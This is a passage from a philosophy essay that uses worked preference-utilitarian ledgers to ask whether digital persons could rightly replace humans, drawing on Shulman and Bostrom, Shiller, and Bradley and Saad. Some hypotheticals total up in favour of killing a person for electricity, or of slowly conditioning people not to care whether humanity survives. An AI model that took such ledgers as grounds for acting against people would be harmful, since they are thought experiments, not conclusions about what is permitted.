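On the strict ledger, perfectly satisfied digital persons cannot make up for killing Ana, and neither could perfectly satisfied humans. The result changes if happiness or other preference-independent goods can outweigh frustration. Singer admits that it is hard to see how to proceed when the two kinds of value clash, and he gives no rate of exchange between them. At a high enough rate, human successors could not outweigh Ana's death, because their own few frustrations made them not worth creating. Perfectly satisfied digital persons have no frustrations, so if they are happy, enough of them would outweigh her death at any finite rate. If each has 100 units of happiness, fifteen would be enough at a rate of 20, and 701 at a rate of 1,000.

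Lexical priority, however, works better for digital persons than for humans. If no amount of happiness could outweigh the slightest frustration, a happy digital person with no unsatisfied preferences would still be worth creating, but no number of them could justify killing Ana. Singer could then protect persons from replacement without implying that no one should ever be created, although it would still be wrong to have human children.

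This escape requires perfect satisfaction, which may be impossible for anyone who wants what people want. Friends lose interest, theories turn out to be false and hardware eventually fails. A designer could avoid these disappointments by giving a mind very few wants, but the mind might then resemble the one that is pleased about the stars, and it would be less clear that its life was good.

### When digital persons already exist

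Shulman and Bostrom separate whether we should create super-beneficiaries from how we should treat them once they exist. They cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argues that humans have a reason not to create beings with a dominant claim to scarce resources. Once such beings exist, a simple utilitarian theory implies that we should give them everything and let humanity perish if humans are no longer useful.

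More ordinary principles could also lead to digital persons replacing humans. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income, and digital persons have at least as strong a claim to it as humans do. If digital persons multiply quickly, an equal payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead spends money where it does the most good, it might fund a year of life for a digital person rather than a day for a human.

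On the strict ledger, killing a human can also come out better here, as it did when Ben was alive and needed a heart. Suppose Ana's share of the electricity could support ten digital persons. Each ends up with 15 units of unsatisfied preference if she keeps the electricity and 5 if they get it. The total is −160 if she lives and −130 if someone kills her and gives them the electricity, so killing her is better by 30.

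How designers shape the new preferences therefore matters a great deal. If the ten digital persons wanted only a few stars, they would have no use for Ana's electricity, and the ledger would give no reason to kill her. Designers could also give each of them a wish, with a weight of 4, that she go on living:

| Outcome on the ledger | Digital persons indifferent to Ana | Digital persons who want her to live |
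|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps the electricity | −160 | −160 |
| Ana dies and they get it | −130 | −170 |

Shulman and Bostrom similarly propose a population in which a large majority are digital minds who fare well and want to uphold the rights of humans. They also suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer. On the debit model, the compromise could even be as good as any alternative, provided it left nobody's preferences less satisfied.

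If we design digital minds to want what suits us, we engineer their consent in advance, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether that is wrong. They note that a digital mind, unlike a human child, may have no natural starting point for its creators to leave alone, and that its designers might be able to keep its preferences from conflicting. Bradley and Saad (2025) are more pessimistic. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, they argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and making unaligned systems that threaten humanity.

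The ledger doesn't account for this worry about engineered consent, since a perfectly contented servant has no unsatisfied preferences. It has a similar weakness when companies replace one digital person with another. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase obsolete minds and run newer editions on the same hardware. If an erased mind wanted to continue, its successor's satisfactions wouldn't cancel the debit. But a company could design minds that see themselves as existing over time and don't mind being erased. Such minds would be persons by Singer's definition but replaceable on the ledger, because they would lack the wish to go on living that protects other persons.

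### Dying out without killing

Digital persons could also replace humans if humans stopped having children. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should stop once we can create artificial creatures that have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently. He starts from the claim that it is wrong to benefit ourselves slightly when future generations would lose much more, even if our choice changes who will exist. He finds no clear line between that claim and a duty to benefit future generations greatly when we would lose comparatively little. Since we could design artificial creatures without our diseases, cruelty or unfulfillable desires, he thinks we should devote the planet's resources to them.

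Shiller rejects forcing this change on living people and doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could gradually dwindle, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims only that stepping aside would be "the good and decent thing", not that having children is wrong or that anyone should stop people from having them.

Shiller's argument requires weaker assumptions than the argument for replacing Ana. Choosing an artificial child over a human one is like the second woman's choice between two possible children, and it takes nothing from anyone already alive. However, he also says that our resources would go further with artificial creatures. If that means creating more of them, he needs a reason to think that creating additional good lives is better than not creating them, which Parfit's case doesn't provide.

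The strict debit model supports only half of Shiller's proposal. Human children leave some preferences unsatisfied, so not having them avoids debits. But creating perfectly satisfied artificial creatures is no better than leaving the planet empty, unless living people want such successors. On the credit view, the successors are the main reason to accept the proposal. If the resources for one human life worth +80 could support ten digital lives worth +80 each, choosing the digital lives gains 720, before counting what living people want.

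Childlessness would still thwart some preferences. Ana may want children and also want humanity to continue after her death. Suppose the second wish has a weight of 15, of which 10 is for someone to carry on human art and science and 5 is for biological humans to do so. If humanity dies out and nothing follows, her entry falls by 15. If digital persons take over the art and science, it falls by only 5. The successors improve the ledger here only by giving Ana something she already wanted. Either loss is far smaller than the loss of 70 that killing her would add, and a constraint against killing wouldn't apply to childlessness.

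Shiller doubts that we have any weighty justification for wanting our species to continue, and compares this desire to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* similarly criticizes "human species preservationism", which places the survival of the species above the interests of individuals. Someone who holds this view might delay a cure for ageing by a century, letting billions of people die, to make human extinction one percentage point less likely.

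These are good reasons to doubt that the species has value apart from anyone's interests. But a preference utilitarian can count Ana's wish simply because she has it. Singer counts even a sadist's desires at the most fundamental level, so he can't dismiss her wish as a prejudice. She might give it up if she were fully informed and thinking calmly, in which case he would not count it. If she kept it, it would still be one preference among others. It might also be easy to satisfy, since Shiller allows that a small number of humans could remain for diversity.

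### Changing what people want first

Suppose a government that favours replacing humans with digital persons first removes people's wishes for children and descendants. If removing a desire also cancels its debit, the debit model would then count no loss when humanity dies out.

A rule that lets debits lapse only when people give up a desire of their own accord would be hard to apply to a whole society. Someone who stops caring about human survival after reading Shiller's article and thinking it over has presumably changed her own mind, while someone whose brain a surgeon has altered has not. A person who spends twenty years with a charming digital companion that always speaks well of replacement falls somewhere in between. Asking what she would want if she were fully informed and calm may not settle whether she gave up the desire of her own accord, since the companion has also shaped how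 she reflects.

It would be easier still to begin with people who have no preferences yet. Parents could raise each generation to care a little less about whether humans continue, so that the wish's weight falls from 15 today to 10, then 5, then zero. Nobody would lose a desire, so a rule about removing desires would not apply. Shulman and Bostrom observe that every culture passes on its values to its children, and that people worry more about methods that bypass a child's own mind, such as genetic engineering. A gradual change in upbringing would look much like ordinary education. Humanity's extinction would still leave debits if earlier generations had wanted humanity to go on indefinitely, but not if they had cared only about their grandchildren.
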